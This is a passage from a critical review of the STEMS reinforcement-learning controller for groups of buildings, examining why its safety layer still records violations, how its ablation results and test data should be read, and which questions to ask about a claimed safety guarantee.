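Even with up-to-date proposals, the order of the checks can cause a violation. Suppose eight buildings share a limit of 60 kW, and their proposals add up to 58 kW, including a planned 4 kW battery discharge at building 8. The layer approves the first seven buildings, then blocks building 8's discharge because its battery is already at its minimum charge. This raises the total to 62 kW. If building 8 has only 1 kW of heating to switch off, the total is still 61 kW. A joint correction could have spread the 2 kW reduction over all eight buildings.

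This is a weakness in the design, but it probably didn't cause many of the reported violations. With or without the safety layer, the group's average daily peak was 18% lower than under rule-based control. If the layer had often been needed to keep the group within its limit, it would probably have lowered the peaks noticeably.

Loads outside the layer's control are another possible cause. In *CityLearn v2*, an action chosen in one step takes effect in the next, so the layer has to predict what the appliances and solar panels will do in the meantime. Suppose a building has a limit of 10 kW and its appliances are using 3 kW. The layer could approve 7 kW for the battery and heat pump. If someone turns on an oven and the appliances use 5 kW in the next hour, the building draws 12 kW. The three conditions contain no margin for such changes.

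The battery equation can also be wrong. STEMS predicts the battery's next charge level with the simple equation that Mohammadi and colleagues use, which ignores conversion losses. But the simulated battery loses energy when charging and discharging, loses capacity with use and accepts less power as it fills up.

Suppose the battery retains 95% of the energy when charging and delivers 95% when discharging, and it is at 0.20 with a minimum of 0.10. The layer permits a discharge that should end at exactly 0.10, but losses take the battery to about 0.095. In the next hour, the layer adds enough charging to return to 0.10, but losses leave the battery just short of it. A count with no tolerance would record two hours of violations, although the battery was never more than about half a percentage point below its limit. Repeated every evening, this would produce a violation rate of 8.3%, which is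 more than the reported total.

The simulated cold wave reduces battery capacity by 15%, which adds a larger error. If the safety layer still uses the normal capacity, it makes the same mistake as with the aged battery described earlier.

The limits themselves may also have changed. The training algorithm periodically adjusts "safety constraint parameters" based on the system's performance, but the STEMS paper doesn't specify which parameters change or by how much. If training relaxed a limit, the safety layer could correctly enforce the relaxed limit while the researchers counted violations of the original.

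### Violations of a limit the layer doesn't enforce

Zhang and colleagues count breaches of thermal comfort bounds as safety violations, along with breaches of battery limits and equipment constraints. The layer doesn't enforce comfort bounds, so a cold room can count as a safety violation even if the layer works perfectly. The researchers' explanation of the results during power cuts, that the layer protects the equipment at the expense of comfort, makes sense only if discomfort counts as a violation.

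Their ablation study provides a way to test this idea. An ablation study removes one component of a system at a time to measure its effect. Four of the five versions kept the safety layer:

| Version | Time outside 20–26 °C | Violation rate | Violation rate ÷ discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete STEMS | 13% | 5.6% | 0.43 |
| Without the network for patterns over time | 19% | 8.7% | 0.46 |
| Without the links between buildings | 23% | 9.8% | 0.43 |
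| Without either network | 28% | 12.4% | 0.44 |
| Without the safety layer | 14% | 20.8% | 1.49 |

In every version with a safety layer, the violation rate is between 0.43 and 0.46 times the discomfort. Such a steady ratio is to be expected if nearly all the remaining violations are of comfort limits. For the violation rate to be lower than the discomfort, however, the violation count would have to use comfort bounds other than 20 to 26 °C, or the rate would have to be an average over several kinds of limit.

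The version without a safety layer also fits this explanation. At a ratio of 0.44, discomfort would account for about 6 percentage points of its 20.8% violation rate. The other 15 points would come from violations of the limits that the layer does enforce, and the layer would have prevented almost all of them. The results for STEMS would then be better than the headline figure suggests.

Four averages can't prove this, though. A poorer policy may let rooms get colder and also propose more actions close to the limits, which gives errors in the layer more chances to cause violations. The Belgian battery experiment showed that effect on real equipment. The heat wave also doesn't fit the pattern, because its discomfort of 15% would predict a violation rate of about 6.6%, but the reported rate was 9.6%. Something else may have gone wrong in hot weather. Separate counts for battery charge, building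 power, group imports and comfort would settle the question, and the same simulations could have recorded them.

### What the ablation does establish

Removing the safety layer raised the violation rate from 5.6% to 20.8%. This is the best evidence in the study because the rest of the system stayed the same. It also measures the layer's effect more fairly than the comparison with rule-based control does. The layer accounts for about half of the 29.5-percentage-point difference in violation rate between rule-based control and STEMS, and the learned policies account for the rest.

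With the safety layer, electricity costs were only 1.3% higher and emissions 2.5% higher, and discomfort fell from 14% to 13%. These small differences could be due to chance, and we can't check because the tables give only averages, not the variation between the five seeds. The change in violations is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

The effect could still be smaller than it looks if the researchers trained the policies with the layer and then switched it off. Gadipudi and colleagues showed in robot experiments that policies trained with a layer can come to depend on it. A policy trained without the layer might have learned to avoid more violations by itself.

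*CityLearn v2* recommends the simulator for quick comparisons between control methods, and more detailed simulators for studies that depend on absolute energy use and cost. A large difference between two versions of STEMS is therefore more credible than the prediction that a real neighbourhood would have violations 5.6% of the time.

### Did the policies face unfamiliar data?

The researchers tested the Texas policies on the same year of data they used for training. The dataset covers one year, they trained on all 8,760 hours of it, and the evaluation also covers 12 months. Training took up to 15 passes through the data, so it had probably included each cold night and hot afternoon many times before the test. This matters less for the safety layer, which doesn't learn from the weather. But the ablation shows that the violation rate depends on the policy as well as the layer, and a policy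 might perform worse in a winter it wasn't trained on.

The Vermont test, presented as a test of generalisation to another climate, could have filled this gap. Temperatures there ranged from −28.3 to 35.6 °C, and 23.6% of days counted as cold-wave days. If Zhang and colleagues ran the Texas policies unchanged, a violation rate of 4.8% would be impressive. If they trained new policies in Vermont, the result would show that the method works in a second place, but not that a policy trained in one climate works in another.

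The experiments on the Vermont data could have used newly trained policies or the ones trained on the Texas data. New training is more likely because STEMS has a separate policy for each building, and the Vermont dataset has 47 buildings, all residential, compared with eight buildings of three types in Texas. Running the Texas policies in Vermont would have required a rule for deciding which policy controls which house, and some houses might have got a policy trained on a shop or an office.

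It is also unclear which buildings the researchers simulated. They describe the Texas data as real energy consumption data, but the Texas and Vermont data in *CityLearn v2* come from computer models of buildings that the developers calibrated with real measurements. The neighbourhood in Travis County, Texas, has 100 residential buildings, with data for June to August only. The Vermont neighbourhood has 43 buildings and covers January to March, so it couldn't include a day of 35.6 °C. Zhang and colleagues may have used a later dataset or generated a new one, but another team would need the exact files to repeat the experiment.

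The comparison with MPC also has problems. The paper gives MPC a violation rate of 33.0% in one table and 35.1% in another. The higher figure is also the rate for rule-based control, so it could be a copying error. More seriously, the MPC left the comfort range 65% of the time, compared with 13% for rule-based control. A well-tuned MPC should do better than that in ordinary weather, so the comparison reveals little about how STEMS would perform against one.

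### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

| Question | Answer for STEMS |
|---|---|
| Which limits does the guarantee cover? | Battery charge, each building's power and the group's imports, but not comfort or the group's exports |
| Which assumptions does it need, and does the test meet them? | An accurate battery equation, among others. The simulated battery has losses that the equation omits |
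| What information does the layer use to check a shared limit? | The algorithm doesn't specify the loads assumed for the other buildings |
| What happens when no action is safe, and how often? | An undefined emergency action, with no count of its use |
| What counts as a violation? | Several kinds of breach, including discomfort, in one rate that ignores their size |
| Is there a test of the same system without the layer? | Yes, and the violation rate is 3.7 times as high |
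| Did the policies face data they hadn't trained on? | Not in the Texas weather tests. In Vermont, it depends on whether the researchers trained new policies |
| Do the safety and cost results come from the same controller? | Yes for the main Texas results, whereas Ziadi and colleagues certified a retrained policy |
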